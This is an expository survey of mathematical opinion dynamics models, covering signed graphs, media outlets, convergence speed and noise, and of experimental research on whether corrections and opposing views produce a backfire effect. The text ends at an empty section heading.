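In a signed graph, an arrow with a positive weight represents friendship or trust, and one with a negative weight represents hostility or distrust. In 2013 the control theorist Claudio Altafini published a model of opinion dynamics on such graphs. Opinions can be positive or negative, with zero as neutral. Each agent moves toward its friends' opinions and toward the opposite of its enemies' opinions, so if an enemy is at 0.5, the agent moves toward −0.5.

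Unlike agents under the backfire rule, enemies here move toward the opposite of each other's opinions even when they agree. An agent can also move closer to an enemy it disagrees with. For example, an agent at −0.9 with an enemy at 0.5 moves toward −0.5. No opinion can therefore become stronger than the strongest opinion at the start.

The outcome depends on structural balance, a concept from social psychology that is unrelated to balanced influence. Three people are structurally balanced if all three are friends, or if two are friends and share an enemy. They are unbalanced if all three are enemies, or if two enemies share a friend.

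If every two people in a group are either friends or enemies, and every set of three is balanced, then the group consists of two camps, with friendship within each and hostility between them, although one camp may be empty. One camp contains any chosen person and their friends, and the other contains that person's enemies. Any two of the friends must be friends with each other, any two of the enemies must also be friends with each other, and every friend must be hostile to every enemy, because otherwise some set of three would be unbalanced. When some pairs of people have no tie, the graph is called structurally balanced if it can still be divided into two such camps.

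According to Proskurnikov and Tempo's summary of Altafini's model, if a strongly connected graph is structurally balanced with two camps, each camp agrees internally and the two end at opposite values, such as 0.2 and −0.2. If the graph is not structurally balanced, every opinion converges to zero.

Both results can be explained by rewriting the model so that every agent has a shadow that always holds the opposite opinion. Moving toward the opposite of an enemy's opinion is the same as moving toward the enemy's shadow, so all influence becomes ordinary averaging on a graph with twice as many members. If the original graph is balanced, the larger graph separates into two pieces. One contains the first camp and the shadows of the second, and the other contains the rest. Each piece reaches consensus, so the two camps end at opposite values. If the original graph is unbalanced, the larger graph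 is strongly connected, so every agent must agree with its own shadow, which is possible only at zero.

For example, two friends might start at 0.6 and 0.2, while their two enemies, who are friends with each other, start at 0.4 and −0.4. If everyone has equal influence, the first pair ends at 0.2, which is the average of their own starting opinions and their enemies' with the signs reversed (0.6, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.4). The second pair ends at −0.2, even though one of them started at 0.4. If both members of the second pair had started at 0.4, all four people would have ended at zero.

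The prediction for unbalanced groups is harder to accept. If two members of a large group of friends become enemies while mutual friends still connect them, the graph is unbalanced, and this one feud eventually makes everyone neutral.

On graphs that are not strongly connected, moderates can remain between the camps. Suppose two enemies hear only each other and end with opinions of 0.6 and −0.6. A third agent trusts both, but neither hears it. If the third agent gives the first three times as much weight as the second, its opinion ends at 0.3.

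Proskurnikov and Tempo concede that recent experiments did not support the assumption that people respond to disliked sources in this way, but they defend the models partly for the mathematics they lead to.

### Two hostile groups and a media outlet

Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou (2026), in *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics*, add a source of information to a structurally balanced graph. Each agent belongs to one of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Agents give positive weight to members of their own group and negative weight to members of the other, and may also give weight to a media outlet. The absolute values of each agent's weights add up to 1. The graph is strongly connected.

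Without an outlet, each group reaches internal agreement and the groups end at opposite values, as in Altafini's model. Starting opinions no longer affect the outcome once an outlet is added, but hostility still prevents agents from learning the truth.

One of their examples is a ring of six agents, split into two groups of three neighbours. Each agent hears itself, the agents on either side and an outlet. Suppose the truth is 1, an unbiased outlet reports it, and each agent gives the outlet a weight of 0.4 and itself and its two neighbours 0.2 each. Without hostility, all six agents would reach 1. With hostility, the middle agent in each group ends at 0.78, and the four agents with a neighbour in the other group end at 0.56. Those four end further from the truth because they move toward the opposite of what that neighbour believes, even when the neighbour is nearly right.

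Both groups end with the same average opinion here, although their members' opinions differ from the truth and from one another. Biased outlets can make the group averages differ. The table gives the average opinion in each group for the same ring and weights.

| Reports to the two groups | Averages with hostility | Averages without hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.63 and 0.63 | 1 and 1 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.94 and 0.94 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
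| 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.13 and 0.13 | 1.31 and 0.69 |

When the outlets are biased in opposite directions, hostility widens the gap between the groups from 0.63 to 1. Without hostility, the two biases partly cancel as the groups exchange views, and the average over all six agents is exactly 1.

When both outlets exaggerate, hostile agents end closer to the truth than they do with an unbiased outlet, because hostility pulls opinions toward zero and exaggeration compensates for that. Della Lena and colleagues describe this possibility as surprising, but it depends on the direction of the bias. If both outlets reported 0.5 instead, the averages would fall to 0.31.

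The result also depends on what zero means. If the truth were zero, an unbiased outlet would lead every agent to it, however hostile the groups were. Della Lena and colleagues offer one interpretation with a natural zero, in which opinions are about a policy's benefits and zero means the policy has no effect. People think that whatever helps the other group harms their own, so they take an opponent's praise for the policy as a reason to oppose it. Like BEBA, the model makes less sense on a scale with no natural zero.

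In this model, an information campaign can make one group more accurate and the other less accurate. Suppose members of one group in the ring raise their weight on the unbiased outlet from 0.4 to 0.7 and lower each of their other weights to 0.1. Their average rises from 0.63 to 0.88, while the other group's falls to 0.56. The other group still hears the same outlet, but it now reacts against opponents who are closer to the truth. Della Lena and colleagues conclude that a campaign with unbiased information may increase disagreement unless it reaches both groups.

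One paper compares its model with a 2018 experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, in which liberals and conservatives used NASA data to forecast the amount of Arctic sea ice. At first, conservatives tended to misread the data as showing an increase. When participants exchanged views with party logos displayed, the two sides remained divided. Without the logos, both reached about 90% accuracy. This suggests that political identity can stop people from learning from each other. It doesn't show that participants moved away from their opponents' views, because the division would also have persisted if they had ignored the other side.

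## Strength of influence and the course of polarization over time

If agents average or discount opinions, even weak mutual influence between two groups eventually brings them to agreement. Before then, the population can become more polarized than it was at the start, and a debate may end long before the groups agree.

### Two groups in faint contact

Alvim and colleagues also ran their two-group simulation with an influence of 0.1 between members of different groups. Influence within each group is still 0.5, and the 1,000 agents again start evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with the lower half in one group. The Esteban-Ray score rises and then falls, with or without confirmation bias, because the members of each group converge fairly quickly, forming two distinct camps, and the camps then drift together.

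The averaging version can be worked out directly. At each step, an agent's distance from its own group's average shrinks by 30%, while the gap between the two group averages shrinks by only 10%.

| Step | Beliefs in the lower group | Gap between group averages | Esteban-Ray score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 24 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.45 | 0.45 | 26 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.18 to 0.42 | 0.41 | 44 | 0.046 |
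| 4 | 0.28 to 0.40 | 0.33 | 66 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.41 to 0.42 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.008 |

The groups approach each other from the first step, and the variance falls throughout. The score rises because each group gathers into a single bin, so polarization increases here only in the sense that beliefs become more clustered. At step 4 the score is 66, the value at which two groups with no contact stay forever. It reaches zero at step 10, when both groups have entered the middle bin, although their averages are still 0.17 apart. With discounting, the score takes about 15 steps to reach zero.

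A similar rise and fall occurs when the agents start in three camps and the boundary between the two groups runs through the middle one. Each half of the middle camp joins the outer camp in its own group, so three camps become two before those two merge.

### How fast the gap closes

The speed of the second phase follows from a short calculation, offered here as an illustration rather than as a result from Alvim and colleagues. Suppose two equal groups have each agreed internally, the gap between them is $d$, and the influence between members of different groups is $b$. Half of an agent's influencers belong to the other group, and each of them pulls the agent by $bd$. The other half, including the agent itself, share its belief and exert no pull. Dividing the total by the number of influencers gives a movement of $bd/2$. Both groups move, so under averaging the gap shrinks at each step by

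$$b\,d.$$

Discounting multiplies every pull by $1-d$, so the gap shrinks by

$$b\,d\,(1-d).$$

With $b=0.1$, the gap takes the following number of steps to fall to 0.2:

| Starting gap | Averaging | Discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 37 |
| 0.99 | 16 | 62 |
| 0.999 | 16 | 86 |

The starting gap hardly matters under averaging, but under discounting the delay grows without limit as the gap approaches 1. At a gap of 0.999, each agent gives members of the other group a thousandth of their normal weight, and that weight grows by only about 10% per step. Confirmation bias therefore causes the longest delays between groups that are almost completely opposed.

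Neither formula includes influence within the groups, because once each group agrees internally, only influence between the groups matters. Reducing $b$ to 0.01 makes every figure in the table about ten times as large.

Golub and Jackson (2011), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, studied how quickly opinions converge on large random networks when agents average their contacts' opinions with equal weight. If two groups of equal size have each agreed internally, each step multiplies the gap between their opinions by $h$, the share of contacts within a group minus the share outside it. When three quarters of contacts are within the group, $h$ is 0.5 and the gap halves at every step. When 99% are, $h$ is 0.98 and halving takes about 34 steps.

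Golub and Jackson extended $h$ to any number of groups of different sizes. They proved that a network of $n$ people comes very close to consensus in about

$$\frac{\ln n}{\ln(1/h)}$$

steps, and that this estimate is usually right to within a factor of two. For two equal groups with 1,000 people in all, it gives about 10 steps when $h=0.5$ and about 340 when $h=0.98$.

When people average opinions, doubling everyone's number of contacts has almost no effect on the time they take to agree, provided the share of contacts between groups stays the same and the network isn't too sparse. More conversation speeds up agreement only if a larger share of it is between groups. In contrast, a rumour that people repeat after hearing it once spreads faster when everyone has more contacts.

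### Two sources competing for a listener

The strength of influence can also determine where beliefs end up. Another illustrative calculation, again not from Alvim and colleagues, has one listener with belief $x$ and two sources that never change, one at 0 and the other at 1. Their influences on the listener are $w_0$ and $w_1$. Under averaging, the listener's movement is proportional to

$$w_1(1-x)-w_0\,x.$$

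This is zero when $x=w_1/(w_0+w_1)$. If the source at 1 has weight 0.6 and the source at 0 has weight 0.4, the listener settles at 0.6.

Discounting multiplies the first pull by $x$, which is one minus the gap to the upper source, and the second by $1-x$. The movement is then proportional to

$$(w_1-w_0)\,x\,(1-x).$$

For any $x$ between 0 and 1, this has the same sign as $w_1-w_0$. The listener therefore keeps moving toward the stronger source and ends in complete agreement with it, whatever the starting belief. As the listener approaches the stronger source, that source gains influence and the weaker one loses it.

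However, the listener moves toward the stronger source slowly. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the usual division by the number of influencers (three, counting the listener), a listener who starts at 0.5 takes about 33 steps to reach 0.9. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the same change takes about 330 steps. An averaging listener who starts at 0.5 comes within 0.01 of the compromise at 0.6 in six steps.

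The stronger source also pulls the listener all the way to its own position only if the two sources are at the ends of the scale. If they are at 0.1 and 0.9, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, a discounting listener settles at 0.7 and an averaging one at 0.58. Discounting still favours the stronger source, but the weaker one keeps some influence because its distance from the listener never reaches 1.

### When the long run is too long

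The consensus theorem for discounting is almost useless for predicting when a large group will agree. For 1,000 agents with beliefs up to 0.8 apart and a weakest influence of 0.1, the minimum fall in the highest belief guaranteed by the proof over 999 steps is less than 10^−4600. But with the same values, two groups that each agree internally narrow the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.2 in 28 steps.

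The models also don't specify how much time a step represents. If a step is a week, 28 steps take about six months. If the influence between the groups is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the same change takes more than 50 years, and the gap shrinks by less than 0.01 in the first year. A survey would probably not detect such a small change, so this population would look the same as one whose groups had no contact.

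Xing and Johansson (2022), in *Transient Behavior of Gossip Opinion Dynamics with Community Structure*, argue that elections and online discussions often end before the long-run result applies. In their model, pairs of agents meet at random and move to the midpoint of their opinions, except for stubborn agents, who never move. There are two communities, and the strength of each tie determines how often the two agents meet. Xing and Johansson proved that the early course of opinion depends on which ties are strongest:

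- If ties within communities are much stronger than all others, each community soon gathers around its own starting average. These temporary clusters last longer the more the ties within communities outweigh those between them and those to stubborn agents.
- If ties between communities are about as strong as ties within them, and stubborn agents have little influence, most agents soon gather around the average of the whole population.
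- If stubborn agents have the most influence, opinions quickly approach their long-run pattern.

The temporary clusters depend on the ordinary agents' starting opinions and ties to one another, whereas the average long-run opinions depend on the stubborn agents. The early clusters can therefore be a poor guide to the final ones. Xing and Johansson suggest comparing how long a discussion has run with how long temporary clusters should last, which requires estimating how strong the ties are.

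Temporary polarization can have lasting consequences if people make a decision while they are polarized. Golub and Jackson describe a society that votes on a factual question, such as whether a threat to national security exists. Suppose 27 of the 60 people in the majority group and all 40 people in the minority group start with evidence for the right answer. If they vote immediately, the right answer wins 67 to 33.

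If people instead talk first, mostly within their own groups, the majority settles at its own average of 27/60, or 0.45, and its members all vote for the wrong answer, which wins by 60 to 40. After enough conversation between the groups, everyone approaches the overall average of 0.67 (if all have equal influence) and votes correctly. Golub and Jackson show that a correct vote takes longer to reach when homophily is stronger.

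They also cite polls about Iraq as evidence that factual disagreements can persist. In October 2004, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. By March 2006 the figures were 41% and 7%. The gap had narrowed from 38 points to 34, and at that percentage rate of decline it would take between eight and nine years to halve. Two polls aren't enough to tell whether it would eventually disappear. Averaging between the parties would have raised the Democrats' figure, but both figures fell, so influence between the parties can't be the whole explanation.

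### Random changes of opinion

Most of the models so far include chance only in the starting beliefs or in who meets whom. But people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to anyone's influence, and modellers represent this as noise. Adding even a little noise can overturn a result about permanent disagreement.

In the earlier group of eight, for example, a confidence bound of 0.25 left four agents at 0.2675 and four at 0.7325. Suppose one of the lower four independently changes its mind and moves to 0.5. It is now within 0.25 of both camps, so it and all the others hear each other. After one step the camps are at 0.33 and 0.69, and after three they are at 0.42 and 0.63, close enough to hear each other directly. At the fourth step all eight agree at 0.54. Recreating the split would require several agents to move the same way at about the same time, which is much less likely.

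In simulations by Mäs, Flache and Helbing (2010, *Individualization as Driving Force of Clustering Phenomena in Humans*), a small chance of influence from agents beyond the confidence bound eventually merged all clusters into one. Weak random changes of opinion also merged the clusters, and the single cluster then wandered along the opinion scale. Stronger random changes separated many individuals from the main cluster but didn't produce stable new clusters, and very strong ones scattered opinions at random.

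Mäs and colleagues therefore made the noise depend on conformity. In their model, all agents influence each other, and similar agents do so more strongly. An agent's random opinion changes become larger as more agents share its opinion, which represents people's wish to be different. Even when 100 agents started with exactly the same opinion, the population broke into clusters if the noise was neither too weak nor too strong. Small clusters were fairly stable but sometimes drifted into each other and merged, and large ones eventually split. This is a good explanation of lasting diversity but a weaker one of two opposed camps, because the number of clusters varies with the settings and over time.

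Clusters may take a long time to drift together. *A Utility-Driven Bounded-Confidence Model for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) derives the expected time for two equal clusters that start at 0 and 1, assuming that they merge as soon as their average opinions come within the confidence bound. Large clusters move slowly because their members' random changes mostly cancel out. If 100 agents each shift independently by about 0.01 per step, their average shifts by only about 0.001 per step and typically takes tens of thousands of steps to drift by 0.25.

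The effect of noise also depends on where it enters the process. *Noise and opinion dynamics* (Steiglechner, Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of noise in the pairwise bounded confidence model, with 100 agents and 100,000 meetings per run. Without noise, agreement required a confidence bound of about 0.3 or more.

- **Noise in the confidence bound.** Agents are sometimes more open and sometimes less. With enough of this noise, the group agreed however small the average bound was.
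- **Noise after a conversation.** An agent that has just moved toward another shifts by a further random amount. A little of this noise helped agreement, but it prevented agreement once its typical size exceeded about a quarter of the confidence bound.
- **Unrelated jumps.** Opinions occasionally change outside any conversation. These too helped only when they were small and rare.
- **Ambiguous messages.** A listener hears a distorted version of the speaker's opinion. A moderate amount of distortion brought agreement at bounds down to about 0.1.

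More meetings widened the range of bounds at which noise led to agreement. Some of the disagreement in these simulations was therefore probably temporary.

Ambiguity can also make the shared opinion more extreme. An agent at 1, the end of the scale, can only seem more moderate when its message is distorted, because no message can go past 1. Moderates are then more likely to accept the message. Steiglechner and colleagues started their agents from survey data on Americans' concern about climate change. With the best combination of ambiguity and confirmation bias, 77% of runs ended in agreement on high concern, compared with at most 36% for any other kind of noise. But in their general simulations the drift toward extremes disappeared with 1,000 agents, so the result is weak evidence about a whole country.

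Small random changes in opinion can undo a split much more easily when the two camps ignore each other than when they repel each other. Under the earlier backfire rule with $c=0.5$ and camps at 0 and 1, if an agent from the lower camp wanders to 0.4, its own camp pulls it back and the upper camp pushes it the same way. Any agent that stays below 0.5 returns to 0, whereas under bounded confidence an agent in the middle can bring the camps together.

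New people entering a population can also end polarization and restart it. *Opinion Dynamics with Continuous Age Structure* (2025) uses a bounded confidence model in which newcomers arrive with random opinions. Some newcomers connect nearby clusters and help them merge. In one simulation, two clusters repeatedly merged into a brief consensus. Newcomers whose opinions were too far from that consensus to be influenced by it formed two new clusters, which later merged in turn.

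## Whether people show the backfire effect

A simulated group can agree or split depending on whether its agents move away from views far from their own. Experiments cited as evidence that people do this have tested three different claims, which modelers often treat as one.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.8 to the false claim that a vaccine causes a certain illness. If a correction raises that probability to 0.85, this is factual backfire, the backfire effect in its original sense. If the person reads one study that supports the claim and one that contradicts it and moves to 0.85, while someone at 0.2 reads the same two studies and moves to 0.15, this is divergence on mixed evidence. If the person moves to 0.85 after learning only that somebody else is at 0.1, this is repulsion, which is what the backfire rule assumes.

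Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A correction contains reasons and usually comes from a journalist or an expert, whereas an agent in most models receives only another agent's opinion, expressed as a number.

### The experiments that named the effect

Nyhan and Reifler made the term "backfire effect" widely known with *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In 2005 and 2006 they gave mock news articles to undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Each article contained a misleading claim by a politician, and some students, chosen at random, read a version that also corrected the claim. The students gave their opinion only once, after reading, because people who have already stated an answer tend to stay close to it.

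One article quoted President Bush on the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active programme to make them just before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read the correction were twice as likely to agree that Iraq had had such weapons as conservatives who did not read it. Among the remaining students, 13% of those who read the correction agreed, compared with 22% of those who did not.

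| Claim | Students inclined to believe it | Effect of the correction on them |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons (2005) | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 32% to 64% |
| Iraq had banned weapons (2006) | Conservatives | Agreement fell |
| Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% |
| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No significant change |

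A fifth experiment, about the reasons for the war in Afghanistan, produced no significant result. Backfire appeared in two of the five experiments, both times in a small group. The first result came from 33 conservatives and the tax result from 60. If about half of the 33 read the correction, the difference between 32% and 64% is about five people.

Nyhan and Reifler thought that people who argue hard against an unwelcome correction may end up with more arguments for their own side in mind than they had before. They doubted that distrust of the media could explain the backfire effect on its own, because a reader who distrusts a newspaper should ignore the correction rather than move the other way. Bayes' rule implies the same, unless the reader thinks the newspaper is more likely to report a claim when it is false than when it is true. In 2006 they also labelled some articles as coming from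 the *New York Times* and others from Fox News, but the label made no detectable difference.

They could only guess why the Iraq result reversed within a few months. By then, the Bush administration was putting less emphasis on the weapons and conservatives saw the war as less important. The second experiment also used a simpler question. They looked separately at students who named Iraq as the country's most important problem. Among the conservatives in that group, the correction had no significant effect in either direction, but only eight students in the group were right of centre.

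### Larger tests

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same effect with far more people. An early draft covered 8,100 people and 36 issues and, according to Poynter (2016), showed backfire on only one, the Iraqi weapons. The final version covers more than 10,100 people and 52 issues in five experiments. Wood and Porter chose polarized issues on which backfire seemed likely, but they report that no correction triggered it.

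Most corrections also had the intended effect. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved people's answers on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Politics may have made some people harder to correct, but almost nothing in these results suggests that it made corrections backfire.

Nyhan and Reifler later worked with Wood and Porter on an experiment that corrected a statement by Donald Trump about crime. People's beliefs became more accurate whichever candidate they supported. *Processing political misinformation* also reports two experiments on beliefs about Trump's statements. In both, belief in false statements stayed below its starting level after an explanation.

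### Unreliable answers

If people answer the same question differently from one week to the next, some will seem to have moved in the wrong direction after a correction. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) suspected that this accounts for many reported cases. Single questions usually give less reliable answers than sets of questions, and in the studies they reviewed, 37% of single-question measures showed backfire, compared with 8% of measures based on several questions.

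Part of the problem is regression to the mean. Suppose people rate a false claim from 0 to 10 twice, with an average of 5 and the same spread both times, and the correlation between the two ratings is 0.4. People who answer 1 the first time will answer 3.4 on average the second time, even if nothing happens in between. If a correction lowers everyone's second answer by one point, these people will still go from 1 to 2.4 on average, and the correction will appear to have backfired. With a correlation of 0.85, they would go from 1 to 0.6.

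Regression to the mean can't explain Nyhan and Reifler's results, because they asked each student once and compared randomly assigned groups. But unreliable answers also make differences between small groups vary more by chance, and when researchers have found backfire, it has nearly always been in a subgroup, such as people worried about the side effects of vaccines, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, or well-informed supporters of Sarah Palin. Someone who checks enough subgroups will find a few that moved the wrong way by chance.

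In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested for the effect by asking 388 people in one experiment and 532 in another to rate 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart. The claims ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. Some people read a correction right after the first rating, while others only rated the claims.

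In the first experiment, belief rose by at least two points in about 13% of the ratings that followed a correction, compared with 24% of the ratings from people who had read no correction. Belief may rise without a correction partly because a claim seems more plausible the second time one sees it. An increase after a correction is therefore not enough to show that the correction backfired. Such increases were not significantly more common with a correction than without one for any claim in either experiment.

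The increases were most common for claims on which uncorrected people gave inconsistent answers. Across claims, the correlation between the reliability of these answers and the rate of increase was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. Inconsistent answers may come from a poorly worded question or from people who have no settled opinion. Corrections were no more likely to backfire for claims that people considered important or believed strongly. This counts against the usual explanation, that people are defending beliefs that matter to them.

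A correction could also backfire by repeating the false claim and so making it more familiar. The best-known evidence for this is an unpublished study in which readers of a "myths and facts" flyer about flu vaccine had less favourable attitudes to vaccination than people who hadn't seen it. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports an attempt to replicate a later vaccine experiment that had found a similar effect. This time the researchers measured each outcome with several questions and added a version that listed only the myths, which should have made backfire more likely, but they did not find the effect.

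### Whether science corrections work

A 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Chan and Albarracin concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. After they corrected some coding errors, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which is not significantly different from zero. An average near zero is not evidence that debunking pushes people further toward the false claim.

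It isn't good evidence that corrections fail, either. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the average combined two different effects. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, gives the example of a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. It would make no sense to average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet did nothing.

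In an experiment, people might rate their belief in a claim at 10 out of 100, then at 50 after reading a false report, and at 30 after a correction. The correction removed 20 points of the report's influence and left 20. The meta-analysis counted the reduction as positive and the remaining influence as negative, so these two results would average zero. When Simmons separated the two, corrections reduced belief by an average of 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 standard deviations of the false information's influence remained.

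Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, use a different statistical model and estimate a somewhat lower effect of corrections, 0.39. They write that they never suggested corrections had no effect, and that they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate false beliefs rather than just weaken them. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so combining them let the analysis use more of the data.

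They also found signs that researchers leave studies of ineffective corrections unpublished. If so, the true effect of corrections may be smaller than either figure. The two sides therefore disagree more about what counts as success than about whether corrections help.

Chan and Albarracin add that a negative combined average would have indicated backfire, but this is wrong if backfire means that a correction strengthens belief. If the correction in the example had lowered belief only from 50 to 40, it would have removed 10 points and left 30. The average would be −10, even though the correction reduced belief. Backfire would require a rating above 50 after the correction.

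### Why false beliefs last

By 2021 Nyhan had come to regard backfire as extremely rare. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021), he writes that journalists and other researchers had read far more into the 2010 paper than its results supported. But the false beliefs had lasted, and in a 2015 poll 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

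One reason is that the effect of a correction fades. When Barack Obama released a detailed birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had returned to its earlier level. Politicians and sympathetic media may also keep repeating a claim long after a correction appears.

Corrections also often fail to reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Experiments can't reveal this problem because researchers show the correction to every participant assigned to see it.

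A modeller can represent these causes without a backfire rule. Agents who partly return to their starting beliefs behave like people for whom a correction wears off. If the influence graph has no arrow from a fact-checker to the agents who believe a claim, the correction never reaches them.

Some studies do report backfire. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites one in which Republicans became less supportive of policies against climate change after reading about its possible effects on health. However, the study measured support for a policy, and a person could accept every fact in such a message and still resent what looks like an attempt to win their support.

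Researchers also use "backfire" for unwanted effects other than a correction strengthening someone's belief in a false claim. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested short videos that teach people to recognise manipulative techniques. The videos made some viewers less confident that they could detect manipulation and more willing to share certain manipulative posts, though these effects were typically small. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of responses to health misinformation, cites reviews that found no backfire, but also research suggesting that fact-checks and media literacy tips can make people more suspicious of true information.

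### Mixed evidence and opposed attitudes

The classic evidence for divergence is the 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two studies with opposite findings to 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Both sides judged the study that agreed with them to be better conducted and more convincing. Afterwards, both sides reported that they had become more convinced of their own view.

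The students reported their own change of attitude, and people may judge such changes poorly. Someone who has spent ten minutes finding faults in an unwelcome study may feel more certain without changing their answer to the original question. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993), participants again reported becoming more extreme, but comparing their attitudes before and after did not show this. Kuhn and Lao also found, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), that polarization was not the usual response to mixed evidence.

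Comparing people's earlier and later answers may miss some real change, because a person who already chose the most extreme answer can't choose a more extreme one later. This problem is smaller in studies that include moderates.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave people information about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty in three large survey experiments. People on both sides tended to shift their views in the direction of the information. Nyhan describes such parallel changes as a common result in recent work. If a report raises supporters' average opinion from 0.80 to 0.83 and opponents' from 0.20 to 0.23, both groups have learned from it but remain 0.60 apart.

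People can also accept a fact but interpret it in a way that suits them. As Nyhan notes, they may agree on what happened but disagree about who is to blame, or express distrust of the information even as their answers become more accurate. An agent with a single belief can't do this. Researchers who asked people only about policy might therefore conclude that the evidence had no effect, and those who asked only about facts might conclude that the two sides were about to agree.

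The results put a limit on one model of confirmation bias. In Dandekar and colleagues' biased assimilation rule, perfectly balanced evidence leaves an agent's belief unchanged if the strength of bias, $b$, is exactly 1. With no self-weight and $b=2$, an agent at 0.8 moves to

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}\approx0.94,$$

and an agent at 0.2 moves to 0.06. With $b=0.5$, they move closer together, to 0.67 and 0.33. Divergence on balanced evidence therefore requires a bias above 1, and the experiments that measured attitudes directly give little sign of one. They don't rule out a weaker bias, which in this model can still preserve two camps if most of people's ties are within their own camp.

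### Hearing a distant opinion

In *Is there negative social influence?*, Takács, Flache and Mäs (2014) tested how far someone's opinion moves when the only new information is another person's opinion, which experiments on corrections and mixed evidence don't show. They ran the study at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. They wanted to separate two possible causes of repulsion, a large difference of opinion and dislike of the other person, because people who disagree often come to dislike each other.

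In the first experiment, 89 sociology students gave opinions from 0 to 100 on issues that had no factual answer. Each student then saw one anonymous person's opinion on one issue, rated how much they would probably like that person, and gave their own opinion on the issue again. Each student did this seven to nine times with different issues and people, which gave 617 usable cases.

On average, students moved toward the other person's opinion, and the shift grew roughly linearly with the gap between them. According to the equation that Takács and colleagues fitted, the average student moved about 2 points toward an opinion 20 points away, 8 points when the gap was 40, 13 when it was 60, and 17 when it was 80. Under the backfire rule, students should have moved away from the most distant opinions. If they had instead discounted distant views strongly enough, the shift would have grown at first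 and then shrunk. Under Alvim and colleagues' discounting rule, for example, gaps of 20 and 80 would have produced the same shift.

The equation does predict a slight shift away from the other person's opinion when the two opinions are less than about 13 points apart. Takács and colleagues interpret this as a weak general tendency to be different from others. But the shift is partly arithmetic, since a student who agrees exactly with the other person can only stay put or move away.

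The second experiment paired 100 students with real partners in the same session. In one treatment, students again saw only their partner's opinion. In the other, they first learned something that might make them dislike the partner: that the partner studied a different subject, had refused to cooperate in a game, or had chosen to send an unfriendly message. The table shows how students responded when they first saw their partner's opinion.

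| Response | Opinion only | Average starting gap | Dislike induced | Average starting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved toward partner | 34.7% | 36.8 | 33.0% | 37.7 |
| Did not move | 57.9% | 23.4 | 58.3% | 26.5 |
| Moved away | 7.4% | 22.8 | 8.7% | 17.4 |

Students who moved away had started closer to their partner, on average, than those who moved toward the partner, which is the opposite of what the backfire rule predicts. After further exchanges, in which students could also send each other persuasive messages, about 54% in each treatment had moved toward their partner, and still only 7.6% and 9.4% had moved away.

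Dislike made little difference. Even students who disliked their partner and disagreed strongly moved toward the partner on average. However, many students in this treatment didn't dislike their partner. Non-cooperation lowered the liking score by about 18 points out of 100 and an unfriendly message lowered it by about 12, but not every partner had done these things. The average score was 57, above the neutral point of 50 and only slightly below the average of 60 in the other treatment.

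Regression to the mean may also explain some of the pull from distant opinions. A student whose first answer was unusually high will probably give a lower one the second time, which brings the student closer to anyone far below. Neither experiment included a group that answered twice without seeing another opinion, which would have shown how large this effect was. The effect probably wasn't large, since more than half of the students' opinions in the second experiment didn't change after the first exposure.

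The ends of the scale also made repulsion harder to detect when the gap between opinions was largest. A student at 90 with a partner at 10 has 80 points of room to move closer and only 10 to move away. This limited room could shrink an average shift away from the partner, but it wouldn't reverse it, and Takács and colleagues observed shifts toward the partner.

The Groningen results contradict some older work. In a 1964 experiment by Sampson and Insko, people tended to make judgments contrary to those of someone they disliked. A failed joint task and an insult had caused the dislike, which was presumably stronger than in Groningen. Other early experiments are harder to interpret because participants heard several opinions at once. People who moved away from an opposing group may have been following more extreme members of their own group.

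Takács and colleagues kept group membership out of their experiments as far as they could and had the students communicate anonymously by computer. They acknowledge that people might respond differently face to face, or when the other person belongs to a group they reject. Political arguments usually involve such groups.

### Opposing views outside the laboratory

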